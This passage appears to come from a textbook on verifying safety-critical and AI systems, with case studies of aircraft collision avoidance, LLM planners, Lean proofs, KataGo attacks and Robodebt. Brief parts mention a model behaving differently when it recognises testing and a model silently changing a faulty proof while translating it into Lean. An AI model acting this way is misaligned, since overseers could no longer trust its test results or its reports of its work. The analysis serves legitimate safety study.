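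$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[N(x) \neq f(x)] \times Op(x).$$

Here $N(x)$ is the network's answer, $f(x)$ is the right answer, and $Op(x)$ is the probability of meeting input $x$ in use. The term in brackets is 1 when the network is wrong and 0 when it is right. A mistake on a common input therefore adds more to the rate than one on a rare input. Some of the error may be impossible to remove by training, for example when two people would label the same image differently.

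Testers can estimate this rate by running the system on inputs drawn at random from real use. If the system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about $3/n$. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, since $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.049.

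Aircraft makers have to show that a system is expected to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, they would need about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night about 342 years. If one failure occurred during the test, the total needed would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

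The calculation also depends on the conditions of the test, so ten thousand drives in summer are not evidence about driving in snow. Trials that share a cause of failure, such as a thousand photographs of the same road sign, are not independent. Strictly, developers who retrain the network after a failure must start counting again. The evidence is weaker still if the model can recognise when it is being tested, because it may behave differently in use.

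## Aircraft collision avoidance built in three ways

Engineers have built aircraft collision avoidance systems with hand-written rules, a computed table of decisions, and neural networks. Each system receives the position and speed of another aircraft and must choose a manoeuvre, or decide that none is needed, within seconds. The systems for airliners tell pilots to climb or descend, while the one for drones issues turns. Because their tasks are otherwise nearly the same, their faults and proofs are unusually easy to compare.

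### Rules for climbing and descending

Many airliners carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how it works. A computer in each aircraft exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how many seconds remain until they are closest. Above 20,000 feet, it announces "traffic, traffic" when fewer than 48 seconds remain. At 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The two computers coordinate, so if one issues "climb", the other issues "descend".

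The TCAS II design assumes that pilots reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute within five seconds, without asking the air traffic controller first. If the aircraft would still pass too close, the system can raise the target to 2,500 feet a minute. It can also reverse the advisory, so that a pilot who was descending has to climb.

People wrote the many rules in TCAS II. *Requirements specification for process-control systems* presents a formal specification of the system in a language that aviation experts can read without being programmers. It describes TCAS II as a state machine, with tables giving the conditions for moving between states. Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson checked the tables for the kinds of conflict and gap that rule-base checkers look for. One conflict concerned the sensitivity level, which determines how much airspace around the aircraft TCAS II protects. According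 to *Deterministic transitions*, identical conditions in an early version allowed level 4 to change to either level 2 or level 5.

Heimdahl and Leveson compared the conditions on pairs of transitions without working out which states the system could reach. Chan, Anderson and colleagues (1998), in *Model Checking Large Software Specifications*, used a model checker to explore those states for part of a draft specification from March 1993. Their model had about $1.4 \times 10^{65}$ states, so the checker handled them in large sets, each described by a formula. It checked each property in one to six and a half minutes on a workstation of the time.

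This let them test requirements about flying as well as general consistency. One requirement was that TCAS II must never order a faster descent when the aircraft was below 1,450 feet above the ground. The draft broke it because a condition contained a typing error, ">" instead of "≤", so the block on such orders lasted only one step. The researchers had already noticed the error while translating the specification.

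Another requirement was that the advisory and the target speed on the pilot's display agree. The checker found a sequence in which TCAS II issues "descend", strengthens it to "increase descent" and then reverses it to "climb", while the display still shows a target descent of at least 1,500 feet a minute. Chan and colleagues believed that nobody had known about this fault. They had no access to later versions, so they could not tell whether those had it too. The checker also raised a false alarm, because their simplified model let the other aircraft switch from a strong climb to a strong descent in one step, which the full specification forbids.

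### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft bound for Brussels approached each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had version 7 of TCAS II, the most advanced available, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the flights in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The recordings give this sequence:

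| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller orders a descent | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb" | TCAS: "descend" |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory, though they took about 14 seconds to reach the descent rate that pilots are expected to reach within five. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died. It was the first mid-air collision between two aircraft with working collision avoidance systems, according to AINonline's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008).

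The controller in Zurich was working alone and moving between two screens ten feet apart to deal with a late arrival. A visual conflict warning and the main telephone system were both out of service for maintenance. A controller in Karlsruhe, whose screen showed the danger, tried three times to call Zurich. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, while the Zurich controller was busy at the other screen.

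The BFU gives two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew followed his instructions after TCAS had advised the opposite. The BFU also blames contradictory rules about TCAS. The Tupolev's flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one, while the Boeing operator's manual clearly required pilots to follow the advisory, so each crew did what its own procedures taught. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU's objection that TCAS version 7 allows no response to an advisory except following it.

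Albright's (2012) *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937* recounts that two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board had nearly collided in almost identical circumstances in January 2001. Albright adds that the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization did not then specify which instruction took priority. The organisation changed them in 2003 to require pilots to follow the advisory.

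TCAS II also had a weakness in its reversal rules, and neither computer reversed its advisory even though both aircraft were descending. An early enough reversal would have told the Boeing to climb away from the other aircraft. Version 7 could reverse advisories, but it could fail to do so when the two aircraft stayed within about 100 feet of each other's height. Version 7.1, published in 2008, corrected this, and the European Union required airliners to have it from December 2015. The BFU does not list the reversal rules among its causes, which seems right, since people had created the conflict and a reversal would only have offered a way out of it.

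A check for conflicts and gaps in the rules could not have found the weakness, because a rule that keeps "descend" in force is as consistent as one that reverses it. To find the weakness, an analyst has to model both aircraft and include a pilot who does not obey.

### A table of computed decisions

ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS II, replaces many hand-written rules with a table. For each combination of relative position and speed, the table gives a cost for every possible advisory, and the program issues the advisory with the lowest cost. As Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues explain in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, a computer fills in the table beforehand by dynamic programming on a Markov decision process, a model in which moves can have random results.

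Dynamic programming starts at the end and works backwards. Suppose a drone will pass another aircraft, the intruder, in two steps, and we measure the gap between their heights in bands. A gap of 0 when they pass is a collision and carries a penalty of 1,000. If the program waits, then in each step the gap shrinks by one band with probability 1/4, grows by one with probability 1/4 and otherwise stays the same. (From a gap of 0, any change produces a gap of 1.) If it advises a climb, the gap grows by one with probability 3/4 and otherwise stays the same. Each step with an advisory carries a penalty of 10, because needless alerts are a nuisance.

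| Steps left | Gap | Cost of waiting | Cost of climbing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 500 | 260 | Climb |
| 1 | 1 | 250 | 10 | Climb |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 | Wait |
| 2 | 1 | 70 | 12.5 | Climb |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 10 | Wait |

With one step left and a gap of 1, waiting leads to a collision with probability 1/4, so it costs 250 on average. Climbing always avoids the collision and costs 10. For the rows with two steps left, the computer reuses the lowest costs it has already found. Waiting at a gap of 2 leads with probability 1/4 to a gap of 1, where the lowest cost is 10. All other outcomes cost nothing, so waiting costs 2.5 on average.

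Dynamic programming is related to graph search because, like Dijkstra's algorithm, it builds long solutions out of shorter ones. However, it produces a policy instead of a single path.

The developers still choose the costs, the advisories and the model of how intruders fly. If an advisory in the example cost 300 instead of 10, the table would recommend waiting at a gap of 1 with one step left, despite a one-in-four chance of a collision. Even with sensible costs, the best choice at a gap of 0 with one step left ends in a collision a quarter of the time.

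In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues used a formal proof to look for unsafe entries in the ACAS X table. They worked out from the equations of motion when an advisory is safe, without analysing the optimisation, and used a theorem prover to confirm the answer for every case that met their assumptions.

The reasoning resembles the following calculation for a pilot in level flight who takes five seconds to react to "climb" while an intruder flies level at the same height. After reacting, the pilot accelerates upwards at about 8 feet per second squared until reaching 25 feet a second, or 1,500 feet a minute. This takes 3.1 seconds and gains 39 feet. Gaining another 61 feet takes 2.4 seconds more. "Climb" therefore creates a 100-foot gap only if at least 10.6 seconds remain before the aircraft meet.

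Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe conditions with the advisories in a development version of ACAS X and found conflicts. Such a conflict is a good reason to examine a table entry, but it does not prove that a collision would follow, because a later, stronger advisory may still separate the aircraft. In some positions no advisory is safe. Their proof also assumes that the pilot follows the advisories, which the Tupolev's crew did not do.

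### Compressing the table into networks

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, tracks seven quantities, including the distance between the two aircraft, their directions and speeds, and the previous advisory. The original table was hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced it to about 2 gigabytes by removing entries where the values barely change, but that may still be too much for approved aircraft computers. The table has 120 million points, each with a score for five advisories (strong or weak turns to the left or right, or no action), which makes 600 million numbers.

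Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the costs. Each network handles one combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft are at the same height, and takes the other five quantities as inputs. It has six layers of 50 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. Together, the 45 networks have roughly 600,000 weights, a thousandth as many numbers as the table, and fit into 5 megabytes.

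The compression makes the system smaller but harder to repair, because nobody can correct individual entries any more. It also introduces approximation errors, which can change the advisory where two options have similar costs.

Katz and colleagues also used Reluplex to check ten properties that experts expected these networks to have. One property was that the network must order a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and coming closer. They proved this for 42 of the 45 networks. Checks like these are now a standard test for verification tools, including those that use branch and bound.

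These are open-loop properties, which concern a single run of the network. A drone runs a network every second, turns, and feeds its new position into the next run. Closed-loop verification covers this whole cycle, including the aircraft's motion. It matters because a turn command can satisfy the open-loop property and still come too late or be in the wrong direction.

### Searching backwards from a collision

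Manzanas Lopez and colleagues checked ten closed-loop encounters, including a head-on approach and an intruder catching up from behind. Their tools computed every position the drone could reach from a small range of starting positions, and found it safe in all ten. In the encounter from behind, one tool ran out of memory when they varied the starting position in both directions, so they varied it in only one direction.

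In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to cover the whole range of speeds and directions. To make this manageable, they rounded the positions, speeds and angles to a grid before giving them to the networks. They then searched backwards from near-collisions, defined as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation.

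For each group of near-collision states, the search computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each advisory. It runs the network on those earlier positions and discards any where the network would have issued a different advisory. It repeats this until no positions are left, which proves that the aircraft cannot reach that group, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. In the second case, it has found a path from a normal starting point to a near-collision.

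Bak and Tran generously assumed that the sensors are perfect, the drone turns instantly, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. With a coarse grid there were 1,267,200 groups to check, and the search usually found an unsafe path in less than a minute. When they replayed the paths on the original networks without rounding, the paths still led to near-collisions.

In one encounter, a slow drone turns as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but it is too slow to get out of the way. In another, the intruder approaches from behind, and the drone is already moving clear of its path when the network's advisory turns it back in. In a third, the advisory changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the end. At that moment the intruder is directly behind the drone, and the angle to it jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values mean the same direction,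 but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran think the jump probably caused the near-collision.

The usual way to judge these systems is to compare the number of simulated near-collisions with and without them. The turn back into the intruder's path shows a weakness in this method, because a system that prevents many near-collisions can still cause a few that would not otherwise have happened.

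Random simulation would have found some of the failures. When both aircraft flew at the same height, 1.5 million random encounters produced 17 near-collisions on average. When their heights were converging, the average was 0.07, so most batches of that size would have had none. Even 150 million simulations of that kind produced no near-collision with a drone flying faster than 343 feet a second, but the backward search found one at 964 feet a second.

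Simulations by Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, suggest that the assumption of a straight-flying intruder matters a lot. With other conditions chosen at random, there were about 8 near-collisions per million encounters when the intruder flew straight and between 411 and 599 when it kept turning. Sheikhi and Bak consider full verification of the original networks not possible with current tools.

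Bak and Tran proved safety for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. But few drones can reach even the lower speed, which is nearly 1,100 kilometres an hour. The proof applies only to the version with rounded inputs. It also tests for near-collisions only once a second, and at these speeds a drone can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone around a stationary intruder between two tests, or even faster if the intruder is approaching. Bak and Tran note that the method could be extended to continuous time.

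The original table had near-collisions as well. Kyle Julian and colleagues, who developed the networks, reported that replacing the table with networks improved safety in simulated encounters, so the table must have failed in some of them. Those simulations included sensor errors and manoeuvring intruders, and Bak and Tran searched only the networks, so neither study shows how the table would do under Bak and Tran's ideal conditions. The drone that turned too late may have done so because of the table's limited range, while the jump in the angle looks more like a fault of the networks.

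### Why the result does not extend to large models

Bak and Tran point out that their method works for a network of any size, because it runs the network without analysing its weights. The method is limited by the number of inputs. Five inputs with 50 grid steps each give about 312 million combinations, but even a small grey image has far too many to try. Tools that analyse the weights are limited by the size of the network, and one ACAS Xu network has only about a fifth as many weights as the smallest transformer in the 2026 competition. Drones also have equations of motion and an agreed definition of a near-collision, which most tasks for large models lack.

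| | TCAS II | ACAS X table | ACAS Xu networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people wrote | The rules for each advisory | Costs, advisories and a model of how aircraft fly | The same, plus the design and training method of the networks |
| What they proved or checked | Consistency and some flight requirements, for drafts | Conditions under which an advisory is safe | Properties of single runs; with rounding, safety of very fast drones at one-second intervals |
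| What that left out | Pilots who follow the controller; two aircraft descending together | Pilots who do not obey | Most drone speeds; turning intruders; near-collisions between tests |
| How the fault came to light | Encounter analysis and a fatal collision | Comparison of the table with the proved conditions | Backward search from near-collisions |
| Repair | New rules for pilots in 2003, version 7.1 in 2008 | Change the costs or the model and recompute the table | Suggested: a longer range, a "do not turn" advisory, rounded inputs |

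## Systems that combine neural networks with search and rules

An ACAS Xu network's output goes straight to the drone as a turn command, so if the network is wrong, the drone makes the wrong turn. Engineers can instead give part of the job to ordinary code that they can verify. A network can propose answers for a checker to accept or reject, supply the estimates that guide a search, or control a vehicle while a simple program can override it. What engineers can still guarantee when the network is wrong differs among these designs.

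### Language-model plans and a validator

Planning programs read problems in a formal language called PDDL. One file lists the possible actions, with the conditions and effects of each, and another gives the objects, the starting situation and the goal. A language model can read the same files and write a plan. Nothing guarantees that the plan is valid, or that the model will find a valid plan if one exists. But if a plan validator checks each plan, every accepted plan is valid, however the model produced it.

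Until recently, the validator would have rejected nearly every plan a language model wrote. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new tasks for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), using eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The tasks included block-stacking puzzles with up to 477 blocks. Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a task counted as solved only if the validator accepted the plan. The classical planners, which use graph search, had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. In a second round, the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the tasks with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

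| Program | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the underlying puzzle in four of the eight domains even with random names, so it may have been drawing on similar tasks in its training data. But it lost seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the other four, so familiarity with the puzzles does not seem to explain its score.

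*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (July 2025) compared nine language models with the planner Fast Downward and concluded that the models needed classical planning alongside them to perform consistently. The newer scores weaken that conclusion for the number of tasks solved but not for reliability, because the best model still failed on 115 tasks and only the validator separated its good plans from its bad ones.

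With a validator, an engineer can also run both a classical planner and a language model and accept whichever plan passes. Scorpion Maidu solved 31 of the 45 tasks about planetary rovers and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16, while on tasks about making sandwiches Gemini led by 44 to 23. The better scores in each domain add up to 279, so the pair together would have solved at least that many tasks. Running both takes more computing power than running a classical planner alone. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

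The validator accepts a valid plan even if it is much longer than necessary. In the block puzzles, Gemini often put every block on the table and rebuilt the towers. If only the top two blocks in a tower of ten are in the wrong order, this takes 18 moves, while the shortest plan takes four.

Language models can also write the PDDL file. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a model turns a request in ordinary language into a problem file, a classical planner solves it, and a last step puts the plan back into ordinary language. Suppose the dispatcher types "take the fish to the hospital and bring back the empty crates", and the model leaves the crates out of the goal. The planner then returns a plan that correctly delivers the fish but ignores the crates. Some systems use the planner's response to repair the file repeatedly, but a planner can report only that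 a file is badly written or has no solution, so it can't detect that the goal differs from what the dispatcher wanted.

### Mathematical proofs and Lean

The same arrangement now produces mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant like Coq and Isabelle, with more to follow. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

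OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), it did so because a wrong sign invalidated a central argument and a construction that two further manuscripts relied on, and it also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries about the proofs without a Lean version.

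Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. The number of failures strongly affects how far unchecked proofs can be trusted. Suppose a model solves 350 problems and fails on 3,000, and 2 per cent of the failures are wrong proofs that look convincing. Then 60 of the 410 apparent successes, about 15 per cent, are wrong. The number of failures doesn't matter for proofs that Lean has accepted, because Lean would have rejected all 60 wrong ones.

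### What the formal statement leaves out

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but the statement may not mean what its author intended. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a depot never sends out more crates than it has, and writes this as "stock minus crates sent is at least 0". If she declares both quantities as natural numbers, Lean will accept a one-line proof, because its subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0. It evaluates 3 − 5 as 0, so the statement is true even for a depot that has three crates and sends out five.

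A formal proof can also differ from the written one it is meant to confirm. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show this with the claim that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. This is true because the expression equals $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof based on $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The model used the correct factors without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A reader told only that the proof "compiles in Lean" would think the faulty argument was sound.

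They found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for a much more important proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and published a Lean version with it. One lemma in the paper controls a function's first $m$ derivatives using $m + 4$ derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs $m + 5$, so it is weaker, and its proof is somewhat different. An estimate about pressure also has a different bound and argument in Lean.

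Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a genuine solution different from the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch therefore matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, provided the statement at the top of the Lean file is the right one, but it matters a lot to a mathematician who wants to use the lemma with four derivatives in her own work.

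Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve. Their result covers all possible texts, including very ambiguous ones, so a person can still compare one theorem with its Lean version. The checker saves the most work here, because the person has to read the statement and the definitions it uses but can skip the proof. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's claim about the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, in this way, because the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it.

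### A network that guides a search

In A*, the heuristic affects only the order in which the program explores states. The developer of a route planner can replace the straight-line distance estimate with a neural network trained on past journeys, and every route the program returns will still consist of roads on the map, because the search takes its moves from the map. On a finite map, the program will also find a route if there is one, because it will explore every junction it can reach if it has to.

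That second guarantee no longer holds if the network is allowed to discard options. A program that follows only the three roads the network rates highest at each junction can miss the only bridge across a river and report that no route exists.

In either case, the search is no longer guaranteed to find a fastest route. Ordinary training does not prevent a network from overestimating, and an estimate that is too high can make the search return a slower route, as it did on the small map.

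The developer can recover a weaker guarantee by limiting the network's estimate. Let $h$ be the admissible straight-line estimate and $e$ the network's. The program uses whichever is smaller, $e$ or $w \cdot h$, for some chosen $w$ of at least 1. The proof that A* finds a cheapest path relied on a state $n$ on that path that is always waiting to be explored, with its lowest cost $g(n)$ already known. For that state,

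$$f(n) \le g(n) + w \cdot h(n) \le w\,(g(n) + h(n)) \le w\,C,$$

where $C$ is the cost of the cheapest path. The search never takes the goal while a state with a lower $f$ is waiting, so the route it returns costs at most $w\,C$. With $w = 1.2$, a depot whose best route takes 20 minutes never gets one longer than 24, however bad the network is.

The depot can also check a single route afterwards. If the straight-line estimate from the start is 15 minutes and the route takes 18, no other route can be more than 3 minutes faster. When it needs to be certain of getting the fastest route, it can use a verified version of Dijkstra's algorithm instead of the network, such as the one in the library by Abdulaziz and colleagues.

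A language model can also write the heuristic as an ordinary program, which people can at least read. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) compares this with having the model write a policy, which is a program that picks each action without searching. The policies were faster on simple problems, but search with a model-written heuristic solved harder ones.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

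The strongest Go programs also combine a network with a search. The network rates the possible moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses these ratings to explore some continuations more deeply than others. The rules of Go are part of the search, so the program never plays an illegal move. Its moves are not guaranteed to be good, because there are far too many continuations to search them all to the end of the game.

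In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at a strength well above human level, although human amateurs could beat the opponent easily.

An opposing program beat the Go program KataGo by creating a position that KataGo misjudged. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The opponent let KataGo surround a small group, so that KataGo's stones formed a ring, and then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Searching more positions helped, but the opponent still won most of its games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The capture takes many moves, so the search has to rely on the network's estimate long before the capture is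 complete. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers who studied the weakness, used the same method to win 14 of 15 games against a leading program without help from a computer during play.

KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, and the researchers then trained a new opponent that beat the improved version. In 2024 Tom Tseng and several of the original researchers tested defences more systematically. They trained KataGo on hand-made examples of the ring, trained it repeatedly against newly trained opponents, and replaced its network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but new opponents trained against each defended version still beat it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

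This is discouraging because Go is an easy case in several ways. The rules are exact, the program can play millions of practice games against itself, and the winner is clear. The defences failed because each one covered attacks already found, and an opponent can look for new ones.

### A guard around a network

Lui Sha described a different arrangement in 2001, in which a complicated controller runs the system and a simple, verified one takes over when the system gets close to danger. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards of this kind for AI systems because they consider it infeasible to show that a learned component avoids faults. They want the whole system's safety to depend as little as possible on the network.

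Suppose a network drives a car at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour), and a guard brakes when an obstacle is too close. On a dry road the car slows by 6 metres per second every second, so stopping takes $20^2 / (2 \times 6) = 33.3$ metres. The brakes need half a second to respond and the guard checks the distance ten times a second, so the car can travel another 12 metres before it starts to slow. If the guard brakes whenever an obstacle is within 46 metres, the car always stops before hitting a stationary obstacle. This three-line proof covers every possible output of the network.

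It also assumes a dry road. If the car can slow by only 4 metres per second every second, it hits the obstacle at about 40 kilometres an hour. An engineer can use the lower figure in the guard, but the car will then brake much earlier on dry roads too.

The more serious assumption is that the guard receives the distance to every obstacle. If another network estimates those distances from camera images and misses a woman in a wheelchair, the guard will not brake for her. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards for vehicles often need machine learning to perceive their surroundings. They suggest adding simpler or different systems to guard the guards, ending with a conventional system that engineers can verify, such as a radar that stops the car for anything solid.

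Layers help less when they share a weakness. Suppose the driving network makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 situations, and the guard also fails once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million. But if a tenth of the network's mistakes happen because low sun blinds a camera that the guard also uses, both fail about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

Guards that check whether conditions suit the system have the same difficulty. The National Academies report gives the example of a driving system designed only for motorways in daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning can show which road the car is on, but detecting fog takes computer vision, which makes mistakes. Detecting unfamiliar objects is also unreliable, because a network learns to represent only the differences that mattered in training. If a new kind of vehicle differs from the familiar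 ones in some other way, the network may represent it as a familiar one. The report recommends that a car slow down when its vision system cannot identify something 100 metres ahead, which gives the system more time and a closer view.

The guard must also act early enough and have a safe action to take. The "climb" advisory in the earlier calculation needed 10.6 seconds to create a 100-foot gap, so a guard that overrode a bad advisory with eight seconds left would be too late, even if it identified the danger correctly. An aircraft cannot stop, as a car usually can, so its guard needs some other safe action.

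Some guards need no perception, because the facts they check are already in a computer. The depot might let a language model order supplies and add a rule that no payment may exceed £500. A solver can prove that the rule blocks every larger payment, as Amazon's tools do for access policies. The model can still make two payments of £400 to the same supplier on the same day. A limit on the daily total would prevent this. A rule against buying things the depot does not need is much harder to write, because the program would have to represent what the depot needs.

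### When an unverified part is harmless

An unverified neural network cannot cause a particular kind of harm if every route from the network to an action passes through a sound check for that harm. A check is sound if it never accepts an action that would cause the harm. The guarantee holds however unreliable the network is, and even if the check rejects some good proposals.

A neural network's mistakes can easily get past a verified checker if the network also edits the data the checker uses. Suppose a language model drafts a depot's daily routes, and a small verified program rejects any route that takes a van under a bridge too low for it. The model also reads the drivers' messages and corrects the map. A driver writes that Mill Lane now has 3.6 metres of clearance, meaning the width of the road, but the model records this as the height of the bridge. The checker then approves Mill Lane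 for a van 3.2 metres tall. The checker has worked exactly as proved, but it used a map containing the model's mistake, and nobody had thought of the map as one of the model's outputs.

The depot can prevent that by having a person approve every change to a bridge height. If the checker rejects every draft, the vans stay in the yard. No van hits a bridge, but a patient waiting for medicine could be harmed, so the depot also needs a fallback such as the verified search program. Because the checker tests only bridge heights, it will still approve a route through the ambulance bay.

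## Which systems safety analysis should cover

The depot now has a language model that drafts routes, a small verified program that checks them against the bridge heights, and a search program in reserve. Suppose it also has a spreadsheet that decides which customers must pay before delivery. Analysing a program's safety means working out what harm it could do, how that harm could happen, and what evidence there is that it won't. This can take weeks of skilled work for a single program, so the depot can't do it for everything it runs, and neither can a government department with hundreds of programs.

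Lawmakers, standards bodies and researchers mostly use one of four criteria to choose:

- Technique: a system needs analysis if it learned its behaviour from data.
- Consequence: a system needs analysis if it helps to decide something serious, however it works.
- Verifiability: a system needs analysis if existing engineering methods cannot show that it meets its requirements.
- Capability: a system needs analysis if it can do difficult things, or a very wide range of things.

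### Robodebt and MiDAS

Between July 2015 and November 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, widely known as Robodebt, to recover social security payments it believed it had overpaid. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the program took a person's income from tax office records and spread it evenly over the fortnights under review. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, and the person supplied no further information, the government demanded the money back.

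Suppose a woman earns A\$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reporting no income. The tax office has A\$26,000 on record for her, which averages A\$1,000 a fortnight over the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A\$150 a fortnight, the program calculates an overpayment of (1,000 − 150) × 0.5 = A\$425 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or A\$5,525 in total, although she owes nothing.

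The government unlawfully claimed at least A\$1.763 billion in this way from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A\$4,070 each. It recovered about A\$751 million from 381,000 of them. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge approved a further A\$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, and that the affair has cost the government more than A\$2.4 billion. The judge thanked two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving Robodebt notices. A royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

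The fault was in the rule. Its designers assumed that people on benefits earn a steady wage, and the court thought it should have been obvious that many do casual or intermittent work. Austaxpolicy, a blog on tax and welfare policy, adds that Australia had amended its social security laws more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. The specification was also wrong, since the government later admitted that debts based on averaging had no proper legal basis.

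A rule-base checker would have found no errors, because the averaging rule gives exactly one answer for every input. An engineer could also have proved that the code divides correctly. Somebody had to compare the averages with real payslips to find the fault, and a few hundred old cases would probably have been enough.

Michigan's unemployment agency had a similar disaster with MiDAS, an automated system for detecting fraudulent claims. MiDAS flagged more than 50,000 potential fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015, and a first state review found that 93 per cent were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. That is fewer than the roughly 46,500 wrong cases implied by the review, perhaps because some people had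 several cases. The error rate doesn't measure how much fraud the system missed.

According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, MiDAS operated without human supervision, and people lost pay and other assets as a result. Bridge Michigan reports that the state made the errors worse by adding steep penalties, and that a US\$20 million settlement for more than 3,000 people took nearly nine years. Whatever caused the false matches, the agency let them become accusations without checking them. At a 93 per cent error rate, a clerk who reviewed the first hundred cases would have found about 93 wrong.

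### Learned systems only

The best argument for concentrating on learned systems is that other software already has established safety practices. Engineers who build a conventional control program identify its hazards, write a requirement for each, and review and test the code. They follow standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems across industries.

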